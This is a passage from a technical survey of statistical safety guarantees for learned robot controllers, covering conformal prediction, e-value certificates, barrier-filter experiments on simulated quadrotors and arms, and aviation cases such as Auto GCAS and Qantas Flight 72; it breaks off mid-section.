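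Even with the correct formula, engineers currently have no way to derive B from what they know about a machine. In numerical experiments by Fiedler and colleagues, values of B that were too low led to safety violations. *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024) adds that a very high value can stop the algorithm from exploring at all. Fiedler and colleagues propose using a limit on how fast the function can change, which engineers can sometimes get from physics or detailed simulations. *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (2025) instead estimates an upper limit on the norm from data and proves a safety guarantee for the resulting algorithm.

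In *Gaussian Process Data-Driven Hamiltonian for Probabilistic Safe Set Construction*, Kim and colleagues (2026) calculate how large β must be to cover all states jointly. They draw many functions from the Gaussian process and record the largest error of each, measured in standard deviations. In an example with two state variables, covering the whole grid with 99% probability requires β = 5.32. A formula that also covers the points between grid points gives β = 7.33.

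The extra caution of the larger β shrinks the recovered safe set from 71% of the true safe set to 55%. Both values depend on the assumption that the Gaussian process describes the unknown dynamics correctly. That assumption was certain to hold in this example because the researchers had drawn the dynamics from the Gaussian process.

### Split conformal prediction

Split conformal prediction requires no assumption about how the errors are distributed. Engineers measure the model's error on each of n examples that they did not use to build it. For a permitted miss rate α, the margin is the k-th smallest error, where k is (n + 1)(1 − α) rounded up.

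Suppose engineers run 19 brake tests with the wall robot and measure how far each stop exceeds the predicted distance. For α = 5%, k is 19, so the margin is the largest excess, say 0.08 m. If the next stop is drawn in the same way as the tests, each of the 20 stops is equally likely to have the largest excess. The chance that the next stop exceeds its predicted distance by more than 0.08 m is therefore at most 1 in 20.

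This argument assumes that the examples are exchangeable, meaning that reordering them would not change their joint probability. Independent tests under constant conditions satisfy this assumption, but tests on brakes that are wearing out do not, because the latest stop is the most likely to be the longest.

### What a long run costs

The 5% in this example applies to one new stop. To limit the risk over a whole run, engineers often use the union bound, by which the chance of at least one failure is at most the sum of the chances at each step. For a total risk of 5% over 500 steps, each step may have a risk of 0.05/500 = 0.0001.

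The rank k cannot exceed the number of calibration errors, n, so n must be at least 1/α − 1. For α = 0.0001, a finite margin with the guarantee requires at least 9,999 errors. With exactly 9,999, the margin is the largest error. Two barriers raise the minimum to 19,999. In *Koopman Control Barrier Filters in Reinforcement Learning*, Kushwaha and Biron (2026) had too few calibration errors for a finite margin on any of their cart and quadrotor tasks.

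The 10,000 errors from twenty runs of 500 steps are generally not exchangeable, because successive errors in a run tend to be similar. Engineers can instead treat each run as one example and record its largest error. Nineteen runs are enough to limit the risk to 5% over a whole run, as long as the next run is exchangeable with them.

### Why a new policy breaks the guarantee

Suppose the wall robot's calibration runs came from a policy that brakes gently, but a newly trained policy drives faster and brakes at the last moment, when the tyres may slip. The model's errors under the new policy come from a different distribution, so the guarantee no longer holds for the old margin. Kushwaha and Biron measured this effect in simulation, where a margin designed to cover 95% of errors covered as few as 3% under some trained policies.

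Recalibrating with the new policy does not fully solve the problem, because the new margin changes the filter's corrections, which change the states the robot visits and therefore the errors. Engineers need data from the robot running with a given margin to know whether that margin is right.

### Adaptive conformal inference

Adaptive conformal inference, which Gibbs and Candès introduced in 2021, adjusts the margin during operation. It replaces the fixed miss rate α with a working rate αₜ and updates it after each step:

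αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + λ(α − errₜ).

Here errₜ is 1 if the latest error exceeded the margin and 0 otherwise, and λ sets how fast αₜ adjusts. A miss lowers αₜ, which enlarges the margin. The method does not need exchangeability, so the policy can keep learning.

In return, it promises only that the average miss rate approaches α. Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai (2026), in *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference*, give the exact bound. After T steps, the average differs from α by at most

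(max{α₁, 1 − α₁} + λ)/(λT).

With α and α₁ both 5% and λ = 0.01, the guarantee is that the miss rate over T steps differs from α by at most 96/T. After 500 steps, the miss rate could be as high as 24%. The bound on the difference falls to one percentage point after 9,600 steps.

The misses can also be consecutive. After 400 steps without a miss, αₜ has risen from 0.05 to 0.25. Each miss lowers it by only 0.0095, so more than 25 misses can occur in a row before the margin becomes infinite and the fallback must take over. With steps of 0.1 s, those misses last over 2.5 seconds, while the wall robot needs only one second to stop from 2 m/s.

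Huriot and colleagues apply the method to a safety filter that uses camera images. A neural network scores the safety of each proposed action, and a learned fallback takes over if the score is below a threshold. The threshold rises when recent scores have proved too optimistic. In two simulated driving environments, this led to fewer safety violations than a fixed threshold. The guarantee limits how often the main controller's actions lead to a low *learned* score, so it does not directly limit collisions. Huriot and colleagues call it a soft guarantee and do not certify the fallback.

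### Testing whole runs

Engineers can avoid these difficulties by freezing the controller and counting failures in complete runs. If the true risk of failure per run were 5%, the chance of n clean runs would be 0.95ⁿ, which is 5.1% for 58 runs and 4.85% for 59. A controller with a risk of 5% or more would therefore complete 59 clean runs less than 5% of the time, so 59 clean runs support the claim that the risk is at most 5%, with 95% confidence.

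If some runs fail, the exact binomial test adds up the probabilities of that many failures or fewer. For one failure in 100 runs, at a risk of 5%, the sum is

0.95¹⁰⁰ + 100 × 0.05 × 0.95⁹⁹ = 3.7%.

Two failures would raise the sum to 11.8%, so at most one is permitted.

| Runs | Failures permitted | Chance of passing if the risk is 5% | Chance of passing if the risk is 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 59 | 0 | 4.9% | 55% |
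| 100 | 1 | 3.7% | 74% |
| 200 | 4 | 2.6% | 95% |

Good controllers are less likely to fail longer tests. A controller with a true risk of 1% fails the 59-run test almost half the time but usually passes the 200-run test. Establishing a smaller risk takes many more runs. Supporting "at most 1 in 1,000" at the same confidence requires 2,995 runs without a failure.

The test needs no model of the robot and no union bound over steps. It can also pass a controller whose model is often wrong. Kushwaha and Biron show that a model error larger than the margin breaks the barrier condition only if the chosen command satisfies the condition with too little slack, which rarely happens when the robot stays far from the boundary.

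The runs must be independent, and engineers must fix the number of runs in advance. If they keep adding runs until the controller passes, an unsafe controller gets many chances to pass by luck.

### Choosing a margin from fresh runs

Engineers usually want to compare several margins and choose the least restrictive one that is safe enough. Testing each at 95% confidence and choosing the least restrictive one that passes would weaken the guarantee. If five margins all had a risk of exactly 5%, and each had a 5% chance of passing, at least one would pass 23% of the time.

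Kushwaha and Biron avoid this with a fixed sequence:

1. Before collecting data, choose the acceptable risk α, the permitted error probability δ, the number of runs, and a list of margins from largest to smallest.
2. Test the first margin on fresh runs of the complete system.
3. If it passes, test the next margin on new runs.
4. Stop at the first failure and use the last margin that passed.

Suppose engineers plan to test the wall robot with margins of 0.4, 0.2, 0.1 and 0 m, in that order, using 100 runs for each. If they count 0, 1 and 5 collisions for the first three, they choose 0.2 m and don't test 0 m.

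The probability of choosing a margin with a risk above α is at most δ, however long the list. The procedure can return a margin that is too risky only if the first such margin on the list passes its test, and the probability of that is at most δ. The proof does not assume that larger margins are safer.

A larger margin can be worse. In a task where a cart balances a pole, the largest margin made the filter's constraints contradict one another, so the first test failed and the procedure stopped before reaching any usable margin. Kushwaha and Biron then chose a second list of margins before testing it on new runs. Because they chose this list after the first had failed, the error probability for the two rounds together is up to 2δ, or 10% in their tests.

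The certificate covers one frozen controller, one environment and one distribution of starting states, and only the failures that the engineers chose to count. Further training or any adjustment of the margin during operation invalidates it. Kushwaha and Biron ran all their tests in simulation, so their certificates apply to the simulated machines.

Engineers can include several conditions in the test, but the result is then an average over them. If one run in 50 takes place on a wet floor, a controller that always crashes on wet floors and never on dry ones has a crash risk of only 2% and would probably pass the 200-run test.

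### Certificates that are valid at any time

E-values let engineers check the evidence after every step and stop at any time. *Anytime-Valid Certification of Robustness Margins for Safe Control via E-Values* (Trakas, Mirzaeedodangeh and Lindemann, 2026) uses them to reduce a filter's margin during operation.

The method works like a bet against the hypothesis that the margin is too small, for example that the error exceeds the margin with a probability of at least 10% at every step. The evidence starts at 1. The program multiplies it by 1.05 after each step without an excessive error and by 0.55 after each step with one. If the hypothesis is true, the expected multiplier is at most 0.9 × 1.05 + 0.1 × 0.55 = 1, so the evidence does not grow on average. Ville's inequality then implies that the evidence has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20.

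With these multipliers, 62 clean steps are enough to reject the hypothesis at 95% confidence. Each excessive error adds about 13 to the number of clean steps required. A larger bet, which multiplies the evidence by 1.11 after each clean step, requires only 29, the same number as a binomial test with no failures. With that bet, however, a single excessive error permanently reduces the evidence to zero.

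The robot starts with a large margin that engineers already know is safe, and tests several smaller ones in parallel on the same data. It can use the same evidence threshold for all of them without increasing the overall chance of error, because the evidence for a larger margin is never weaker than the evidence for a smaller one.

A certificate shows only that the risk was low at some point during the test. To use the margin now, the robot needs a limit on how much the risk could have risen since then. Trakas and colleagues calculate this limit from changes in the state and the command, plus a known bound on changes in the disturbances. If the possible increase is too large, the robot rejects the certificate. If no smaller margin qualifies, it returns to the large margin.

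With probability at least 1 − δ, the risk of breaking the barrier condition then stays below a chosen limit at every step. The main controller can keep learning. In a simulated maze, the method cut the average margin by up to 48% and the average travel time from 54.4 to 51.3 seconds. The estimated risk never exceeded the limit in 200 runs, but with adaptive conformal inference it exceeded the limit at least once in nearly every run.

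But that limit was 30% per step, which guarantees almost nothing over a whole run. With δ = 20%, the bound on the chance of leaving the safe set reaches 100% five steps after the robot could first reduce its margin. Keeping the total risk to 5% over 500 such steps, with half allotted to δ, would require a limit of about 0.005% per step. Certifying that limit would take more than 70,000 clean steps, so e-values do not remove the need for long runs.

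### Models that learn during flight

In *Neural Barriers*, Pan, Catellani and colleagues (2026) train a neural network during flight to predict the difference between a drone's actual motion and the motion predicted by a simple model. The network is a neural ODE, which learns rates of change, so it can use measurements taken at irregular intervals. The network updates twice a second, its error bound ten times a second and the safety filter a hundred times a second. The researchers tested the system on a 38-gram quadrotor flying a figure eight past two obstacles in a 7.6 m/s wind.

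The drone's error bound comes from weighted conformal prediction, which gives recent errors more weight. If each error counts ρ times as much as the next newer one, the bound is finite only if ρ is at least 1 − α. With α = 0.05, ρ can be 0.95, so old conditions have little effect on the bound after a few dozen measurements. With α = 0.0001, as in the earlier example, ρ must be at least 0.9999. The bound then depends on roughly the last 10,000 measurements, so it would adapt slowly when the wind changes.

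The guarantee also requires the dynamics and the flight path to be sufficiently smooth. Its stated probability applies to each prediction separately. A one-minute flight uses about 600 error bounds, so a 95% chance that each one holds does not imply a 95% chance that all of them hold.

### Conformal control from camera images

In *Pixels to Proofs* (Nath, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2026), a robot plans from camera images without measuring its physical state. A neural network compresses each image into a short list of numbers, and a second network predicts how those numbers will change. Conformal prediction gives a margin for the prediction error and another for a classifier that recognises forbidden situations. The planner then looks for a plan that remains acceptable for all errors within these margins.

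Nath and colleagues divide the permitted risk of prediction errors equally among the steps in the plan. If the permitted risk is 5% over ten steps, each step gets 0.5%, which requires only 199 calibration errors. They assume that errors during operation are exchangeable with the calibration errors, and try to make this assumption realistic by varying the starting states and goals in the calibration runs. The planner also avoids regions unlike the calibration data, which reduces the danger of unfamiliar images but does not prove that the errors are exchangeable.

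| Method | Premise | Promise | May learning continue? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian process, intervals at each state (Fisac and colleagues) | The Gaussian process describes the error | A stated probability at each state | Yes, behind the safety filter |
| Gaussian process, joint bound (Berkenkamp and colleagues) | A known limit on the error's norm | A stated probability for all states and times together | Yes, inside the computed region |
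| Split conformal prediction | Exchangeable errors | A stated probability for one new error | No |
| Adaptive conformal inference (Huriot and colleagues) | The program can score each prediction afterwards | A long-run miss rate | Yes |
| Neural ODE barriers (Pan and colleagues) | Smooth dynamics, and recent errors that represent the next one | A stated probability for each prediction | Yes |
| Control from images (Nath and colleagues) | Errors in operation exchangeable with calibration errors | A stated probability over a planning horizon | No |
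| Fixed-sequence test (Kushwaha and Biron) | Independent fresh runs | A limit on the risk per run, at a stated confidence | No |
| E-values (Trakas and colleagues) | A known safe margin and a limit on how fast risk can rise | A limit on the risk at every step, at a stated confidence | Yes |

Engineers can use different methods at different stages. For two simulated walking and running robots, Kushwaha and Biron let the margin adapt during training, froze it together with the policy, and then used the fixed-sequence test to decide how far to scale the margin up or down. If engineers later retrain the policy, they have to repeat the test on new runs.

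## Controlled experiments with learning controllers

A controlled experiment changes one part of a system, such as the filter or its training data, and keeps the rest the same. It can show which assumption behind a guarantee fails and how much a filter reduces performance, but it cannot rule out rare failures. By the calculation in the previous section, ten runs without a collision are still compatible with a collision risk of up to 26% per run at 95% confidence.

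### A safety filter with a learned model

Kushwaha and Biron tested a CBF filter on ten simulated tasks. In six, a cart balances a pole or a quadrotor flies in two or three dimensions, either holding a position or following a path. In two others, the walking and running robots Walker and HalfCheetah must obey a speed limit. In the last two, a small robot must stay inside a square or a corridor. They trained each policy five times from different random seeds. They tested every policy in 50 normal runs, plus 20 runs for each of several disturbances, such as extra weight.

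The filter predicts motion with a Koopman model, which describes the state by a longer list of numbers z that includes nonlinear functions of the original state. The aim is for the longer list to change almost linearly:

next z ≈ Az + Bu.

The matrices A and B come from recorded data. Because the command u enters linearly, the filter can find the closest permitted command in less than 0.2 milliseconds. It tightens each barrier condition by a margin chosen to cover 95% of the model's errors in runs of one earlier policy, called the collection policy.

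### Why the margins failed

In new runs of the collection policy, the margins covered 94–96% of errors, as intended. Under other trained policies, coverage fell to as little as 3% on the quadrotors and 0.2% on HalfCheetah. Coverage tended to be lower for policies whose actions differed more from the collection policy's.

The cause was that the collection policy gave nearly the same command whenever the system was in the same state. Only about 3% of the variance in its commands was independent of the state, so a fitting program could not separate the effect of the command from the effect of the state.

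Suppose the wall robot always brakes in proportion to its speed, with u = −v, and its controller runs every 0.1 s. The true rule for its next speed is v + 0.1u, which gives 0.9v. The false rule 0.8v − 0.1u also gives 0.9v, although it implies that braking makes the robot go faster. Both rules fit every recorded step exactly until the robot tries a different command.

The learned model of the 3D quadrotor misestimated how strongly the four motors affect vertical speed, with errors of +37%, +352%, +92% and −238%. The last error means the model had the wrong sign for that motor.

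Kushwaha and Biron checked this explanation with three interventions on the tasks where a quadrotor holds its position. First, they increased the random variation in the commands from 0.02 to 0.3, in normalised units. The motor errors shrank to 0.1% in two dimensions and at most 25% in three. Coverage for the policies least like the collection policy rose from 0–4% to 18–96% in two dimensions and from 17–52% to 83–98% in three.

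Fitting the model to data from one of these distant policies also worked, with 96% coverage on new runs of that policy. Keeping the faulty model and recalculating only the margin restored coverage, but the margins became 5 to 13 times as large, and the motors had too little power left to meet the altitude conditions reliably.

The researchers then refitted the quadrotor, Walker and HalfCheetah models using the more varied commands.

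| Task | Median coverage, little variation | Median coverage, more variation | Lowest coverage, more variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2D quadrotor, holding position | 72% | 96% | 18% |
| 2D quadrotor, following a path | 54% | 88% | 39% |
| 3D quadrotor, holding position | 80% | 96% | 85% |
| 3D quadrotor, following a path | 31% | 93% | 78% |
| Walker | 23% | 64% | 29% |
| HalfCheetah | 18% | 53% | 2% |

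Median coverage for the quadrotor recovered to 88–96%, but some individual policies still had poor coverage. The models of Walker and HalfCheetah stayed inaccurate, probably because they do not capture the contact between feet and ground. These two robots therefore relied on the adaptive margin from the previous section. With a fixed margin, the share of steps above the speed limit rose from 2.4% to 31.9% on Walker and from 0% to 72.3% on HalfCheetah.

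### Constraints with and without a barrier

On the six cart and quadrotor tasks, soft actor-critic, a standard learning algorithm, violated no filtered constraint in any normal run when combined with the filter. Without the filter, it violated these constraints in up to 58% of runs. The 250 runs with the filter on each task came from five policies, with 50 runs each, so the results are compatible with a violation risk of up to 5.8% for any one policy at 95% confidence.

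The result also depended on the learning algorithm. With proximal policy optimisation, another common algorithm, 6% of the filtered 3D quadrotor runs violated a filtered constraint.

The quadrotors were safe partly because they seldom came close enough to a barrier for the margin to matter. They did so in at most 3% of steps, compared with 69% on Walker and 99% on HalfCheetah. Even with the filter switched off after training, the quadrotor policies violated a filtered constraint in an average of at most 2.1% of runs on any task.

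The filter did not enforce constraints it had no barrier for. When the 3D quadrotor followed a path, the only barriers were for minimum altitude, and the policies broke some other limit, such as one on speed or angle, in 12.6% of steps. When the quadrotor held its position, they broke one in 6.3% of steps.

Adding a penalty for every violation solved this problem in the tests. The learning program automatically raised the penalty while violations exceeded 1% of steps. The filter and the penalty together reduced violations to 0.0% of steps on both 3D tasks. On the path-following task, the average return (the total reward in a run) fell from 213 to 204. The penalty alone achieved the same there, but on the cart tasks it left 3.6% and 9.6% of runs unsafe, while the combination left none.

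### A heavier quadrotor

When the 3D quadrotor was 5% heavier than in training, it broke the altitude limit in every run. Its simulated motors can change their thrust by only 10% of the amount needed to hover, so the extra weight used up half the available upward correction.

To test whether the learned model caused the failures, Kushwaha and Biron replaced it with the simulator's own physical equations for the normal weight. Under normal conditions, these equations predicted the next step with 10 to 1,000 times less error than the learned model, but they still assumed the wrong weight for the heavier quadrotor, which failed in every run.

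The failures were physically avoidable, however. In a later test that mixed normal and disturbed runs, the researchers chose larger margins for most of the 3D policies, and the heavier quadrotor's failure rate fell to between 0% and 16%. Policies trained with a fixed penalty for violations and no filter also did better than the original filter, failing in 65% and 73% of runs with the heavier quadrotor on the two 3D tasks.

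The learned model did cause failures when the quadrotor was 5% *lighter*. While holding its position, the quadrotor failed in 26% of runs with the learned model and 4% with the physical equations.

### Filters that look one step ahead

For the robot in the square, no run with the filter was unsafe, even under disturbances. In the corridor, 26% of runs with the filter were unsafe, compared with 67% for the same learner without the filter and 16% for a learner with the automatic cost and no filter. The robot in the corridor can push only in the direction it faces, so to avoid a wall it must first turn and then push. A filter that plans one step ahead cannot produce this sequence. In 10.6% of steps the filter could not meet all its barrier conditions, and margins up to eight times as large did not help.

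A designer could have suspected this before training. Kushwaha and Biron calculate how far the motors can change each barrier value in one step and divide that by the margin. The median ratio was 0.91 in the corridor and 1.38 in the square. But they treat any ratio below 2 as a warning, so the task on which the filter succeeded also triggered one.

A filter can also stop a policy from learning. In 4 of 10 training runs on the cart tasks, the policy never improved. In one of these runs, the filter replaced 55% of the possible actions with the same safe action. Those actions all had the same outcome, so training did not favor any of them over the others. Adding a small penalty for each correction made training favor actions that the filter would not change, and all four runs then succeeded.

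### Adding the filter after training

The fixed-sequence test from the previous section can certify policies that learned without a filter. Kushwaha and Biron applied it to 120 such policies, with a risk limit of 5% per run at 95% confidence. Of these, 78 passed on their own and 114 passed with the filter added.

On the cart and quadrotor tasks, the filter barely reduced the average return. On Walker and HalfCheetah, policies trained without a safety cost became certifiable with the filter, but their average return fell from 7,267 to 543 because the filter had to slow the robots down. Engineers can often make an unsafe policy pass by increasing the margin, but the robot may then be of little use.

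### Benchmark errors and withdrawn claims

The study replaces two earlier versions that contained serious errors. Safe-Control-Gym, the software behind the cart and quadrotor tasks, ignored the quadrotor starting ranges that the researchers had set and gave no warning. As a result, about a third of the 2D runs and two thirds of the 3D runs began outside the angle limit. Following the standard figure-eight path exactly also required the 3D quadrotor to exceed its speed limit in 41% of steps.

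Kushwaha and Biron corrected the setup, repeated every experiment and listed the claims that no longer held. They withdrew a reported 96.8% reduction in quadrotor violations because they had measured it with the faulty starts and path. They had also claimed zero violations on the cart task, but a corrected evaluation of the earlier method found violations in about 14% of steps. They no longer claim to formally guarantee safety at every step without losing performance, and they dropped theorems that assumed exchangeable errors.

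One bad data point can also ruin a learned model. In a single recorded step, the quadrotor's heading crossed from one end of its numerical range to the other, which appeared in the data as a jump of 6.15 radians, almost a full turn. This jump distorted the whole fit until the researchers treated angles as points on a circle.

### Learned reachability filters on robots

*ORN-CBF* (Derajić, Bernhard and Hönig, 2025) builds a barrier from a map of the robot's immediate surroundings. A large neural network processes each new map and sets the weights of a small network, which is fast enough for the filter to use at every control step. The small network predicts the correction to the obstacle distance described in the section on solvers.

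Derajić reports tests with a simulated quadrotor that had to cross an area with ten cylindrical obstacles. Its main controller did not account for the obstacles, so the filter alone had to prevent collisions. The comparison filter used a high-order barrier with hand-tuned rates. Each result in the table comes from 200 runs.

| Filter | Success with obstacles of the training size | Success with unseen sizes |
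|---|---|---|
| Network that learns the correction | 91.5% | 90.5% |
| Network that learns the whole barrier | 90.5% | 88.5% |
| Hand-tuned barrier | 58.5% | 45.0% |

The training obstacles had a radius of 0.5 m, and the unseen ones ranged from 0.2 to 1 m. Retuning the hand-made barrier for the new sizes might have improved its result. The learned filters adapted without retraining but still failed in about one run in ten, by colliding or running out of time.

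Derajić also tested the filters on a real delivery robot that drove at constant speed among stationary obstacles, with ten runs per method. The robot completed all ten runs with either learned filter and two with the same planner and no filter. The best unfiltered planner completed seven.

The improvement from two successful runs to ten is very unlikely to be luck, but the difference between seven and ten is less certain. If those two methods were equally reliable and three of their twenty runs failed, all three failures would come from the unfiltered planner about 11% of the time. Derajić warns that the percentages from another ten-run comparison, with pedestrians, have substantial sampling uncertainty.

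For moving obstacles, *CN-CBF* (Derajić, Bernhard and Hönig, 2026) trains a barrier for the robot and a single obstacle, applies it to each obstacle nearby, and combines the results into one barrier. In simulated crowds of 5 to 20 pedestrians who did not try to avoid the robot, this improved success rates by up to 18% over the strongest alternative. In a hardware comparison, a small quadrotor had to avoid five other moving drones. It collided when using each of the two alternative filters, but not when using CN-CBF. Derajić and colleagues state that their design does not by itself certify the barrier condition, or safety when the model or perception is wrong.

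### Filters around policies learned from demonstrations

A diffusion policy is a neural network that imitates recorded demonstrations by turning random noise into a short sequence of actions. It may behave unpredictably in situations unlike the demonstrations. A filter that pushes a robot arm sideways to avoid a person may keep the arm safe but leave it in a position from which the policy cannot finish the task.

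*From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment* (Römer, Balletshofer and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by slowing or stopping the arm along its intended path. The filter computes everywhere the person and the arm could be while the arm continues briefly and then brakes. If this motion meets the safety rule, the arm continues. Otherwise it follows the last braking motion that passed the check. The policy receives camera images and joint angles but no speeds, so its inputs still look normal when the arm slows down.

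In simulation, a ball moved across the table while the arm handled objects. The average success rate was 4% with a CBF filter and 69–72% with path-consistent braking, depending on whether the rule allowed gentle contact. It was 70% with the braking switched off, so braking itself had almost no effect on success. But the original controller, which had no filter and moved the hand directly, succeeded 91% of the time. Römer and colleagues attribute most of this gap to inaccuracies in converting hand movements to joint movements. A user who needs that conversion to use the filter still gets the lower success rate.

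The experiments also included a real Franka arm that sorted blocks beside a person, took blocks from a person's hand, and put a fork into a mouth. The measured feeding tests used a printed face. Success rates, each based on 30 runs, averaged 79% without the filter and 80% with it. In the sorting task, the success rate was 80% with braking and 43% with a CBF filter.

The arm violated the safety rule in every run without the filter, for 56% of the time on average, and had no violations with it. A violation means the arm was moving too fast when contact was possible, not that it hit anyone. Because the filter and the violation count rely on the same model of where a person could be, this result does not independently test that model.

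When the rule allows contact, it limits the energy to 0.265 joules for a freely moving hand and 0.001 joules near the eye. For a moving mass of 3 kg, these limits correspond to speeds of about 0.42 m/s and 0.026 m/s.

Braking works best when the obstacle soon moves away. If a box stays on the intended path, the arm may stay stopped indefinitely. Römer and colleagues leave replanning around such obstacles to future work.

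### A filter learned without a model

Yin, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable Model-Free Safety Filters via Reinforcement Learning*, keep the quadratic program of a predictive filter but learn its coefficients by trial and error. They tested the filter on a simulated cart with a pole, a set of four water tanks and a simple moving mass, adding noise to the controller's commands. They ran each setting 100 times.

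When the cart had to hold a position under the strongest noise, violations occurred in 85% of steps without a filter, 9.6% with an ordinary neural-network filter, and none with the learned program. The learned program also needed only about 1/36 as many calculations per step as a conventional predictive filter.

The conventional filter failed in this setting because its optimisation had no solution. It used a linear approximation of the cart, while the simulation was nonlinear. The comparison would have been fairer if this filter had stored a backup plan, as the predictive filters described earlier do.

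The filter can learn and operate without a model, but proving it safe requires one. Yin and colleagues derive a test that would show the filter keeps a system safe forever, and the test contains the matrices of a linear model. The test also assumes that the solver finds the exact optimum, whereas the learned filter performs a fixed number of steps, typically about ten. The paper reports no filter that has passed the test. Training on real machines is also a problem, because the filter learns from penalties for breaking the constraints.

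### Filters that work from camera images

In *CrossSafe*, Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2026) train a single filter for several two-armed robots. The filter combines colour and depth images with the position and motion of each part of the arms. As in the camera-based filter of Huriot and colleagues, a learned fallback takes over when a network scores the proposed action below a threshold, here zero.

The tests covered five simulated robots and five tasks, such as stacking bowls. The main planner did not account for an extra obstacle that was always in its path.

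| Condition | Runs with a collision | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| No filter | 64.1% | 32.2% |
| Filter, on robots used in training | 39.8% | 23.7% |
| Filter, on a robot not used in training | 49.8% | 29.4% |

The filter prevented many collisions, but far too many remained for use near people, and the robots completed fewer tasks. On one unfamiliar robot, Piper, the collision rate rose from 51.6% to 56.0%, though the average for unfamiliar robots does not show this. The filter was also too slow for real robots, which cannot pause while it runs as a simulation can. It took 73 ms to process each step on a data-centre graphics processor, but the robots needed a command every 40 ms.

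Cameras may also provide less reliable information than distance sensors. *Latent Safety Filtering for Humanoid Locomotion Using Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (2026) compares filters for a walking humanoid. A filter that used only LiDAR, which measures distance with laser light, had a success rate of 50% and a collision rate of 30%. With only camera images, the success rate was 20% and the collision rate 80%.

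Collisions are relatively easy to define because a simulator can calculate the distance between two objects. Tabbara and colleagues train their filter on that distance, so their results do not show whether the filter could prevent other harms, such as spilling a hot drink. A filter for spills would need its own tests and a different training signal, such as the tilt of the cup and the level of the liquid.

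## Records and rules from aircraft, vehicles and industrial robots

Since 2014, US Air Force F-16s have carried a safety filter that takes control from the pilot when the aircraft is about to hit the ground. Its service record includes emergencies that experimenters could not stage, such as a pilot losing consciousness in a steep dive. Airliners, cars and industrial robots also have limits on what the machine may do, and these limits depend on assumptions about sensors, drivers and pedestrians.

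### Automatic ground-collision avoidance

Lyons, Ho and colleagues explain that a pilot can fly a working aircraft into the ground after becoming disoriented or blacking out in a hard turn. Weber (2024), in *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS*, attributes 75% of F-16 pilot deaths to such crashes. The Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL), NASA and the manufacturer Lockheed Martin developed the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) to prevent them.

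Hobbs and colleagues describe a rescue over Arizona in May 2016. A student pilot passed out in a turn at nearly 9 g, and the aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The cockpit warning sounded and the instructor shouted over the radio, but the unconscious pilot could not respond. Auto GCAS rolled the wings level, pulled up, and recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

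Skoog, in *Automatic Collision Avoidance Technology / Fighter Risk Reduction Project*, sets out the method, which repeats three steps throughout the flight:

1. **Predict the recovery.** The program simulates what would happen if a recovery began now, with a short delay, a roll to wings level, a 5 g pull-up and a straight climb.
2. **Scan the terrain.** It collects ground heights from a stored digital map of the area ahead and keeps the highest point in each band of distance. This gives a side view of the ground that the aircraft has to clear.
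3. **Compare the two.** It allows for errors in the aircraft's predicted path and in the terrain profile. If the recovery path would only just clear the ground, the autopilot takes over, flies the recovery and hands control back.

The recovery serves the same purpose as full braking does for the wall robot. The aircraft is in its safe set as long as the simulated recovery clears the terrain.

Earlier systems reacted at a set altitude, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine, while Auto GCAS uses the time left before impact. A rough calculation shows why altitude alone is a poor guide. Suppose an aircraft dives at 200 m/s, takes one second to roll level, and then pulls up along a circular arc. The table gives the height it loses, counting only the acceleration left after gravity.

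| Dive angle | Height lost with a 5 g pull-up | Height lost with a 2.5 g pull-up |
|---|---|---|
| 30 degrees | 240 m | 460 m |
| 60 degrees | 680 m | 1,530 m |

With a 5 g pull-up, a trigger at 300 m would save the aircraft in the shallow dive but not in the steep one. A trigger at 700 m would save it in both, but would also interrupt every deliberate low pass.

### Why nuisance activations shaped the design

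Skoog lists the design criteria in order of priority: do no harm, do not impede the pilot's mission, and prevent collisions. *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023) points out that this ranks preventing collisions, the system's main task, below not interfering. Fighter pilots fly low and dive toward the ground on purpose. An unnecessary pull-up can ruin an attack, and pilots who expect such interruptions may switch the system off.

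Adding margin, the usual way to make a filter safer, would take away airspace that pilots need, so the designers made the recovery late and hard. *Nuisance-free Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System Design* (2025) reports a consensus that an intervention is free of nuisance if it is "timely and aggressive". As the table shows, a late recovery has to be aggressive. A 2.5 g recovery from the steep dive would have to begin at more than twice the height, where many pilots would still be in control and about to pull up themselves.

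Acting late leaves little room for error, so the test team measured how much the navigation, the terrain map and the autopilot each contributed to the total error. Skoog's test plan began with runs that left the pilot at least 4 seconds to react if the system failed, then reduced this to 3, 2 and finally 1.5 seconds. Wright-Patterson Air Force Base reported more than 1,600 automatic recoveries in 141 flight hours. On the last flight, the aircraft flew low enough to kick up dirt from the desert floor without a nuisance activation.

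*AFRL's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, an undated page, credits the system (Auto GCAS) with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014, the highest official count. An earlier AFRL count, which dated the latest confirmed save to July 2020, was 10 aircraft and 11 pilots. In December 2026, Lockheed Martin's head in Israel gave a higher figure of 12 aircraft and at least 13 pilots, according to NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026). AFRL estimates that Auto GCAS can prevent 98% of ground collisions, so even its developers do not present it as a guarantee.

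Israel plans to fit the system to its own F-16s. The F-35 has had it since 2019, and Aviation Week reports that two US Navy jets, the Super Hornet and the Growler, will get it too. The system contains no machine learning. Each type of aircraft needs its own recovery model, because the prediction depends on the aircraft's mass, thrust and external load. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) instead uses control barrier functions on the VISTA F-16, a research jet.

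### Qantas Flight 72

On 7 October 2008, a Qantas Airbus A330 was cruising at 37,000 feet from Singapore to Perth when its flight-control computers suddenly pushed the nose down. ATSB's *In-flight upset* (2011), the final report of Australia's transport accident investigators, records at least 119 people injured, 12 of them seriously. At least 60 passengers were seated without their seat belts fastened, and the pitch-down threw almost everyone unrestrained against the ceiling.

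The computers acted to prevent a stall that was not happening. A wing stalls when its angle of attack, the angle at which it meets the air, is too steep. The A330's computers limit this angle by lowering the nose, whatever the pilot commands. Three separate units measure the angle for them. On this flight, one unit began sending brief false values, or spikes, and labelled them as valid, while the other two worked normally.

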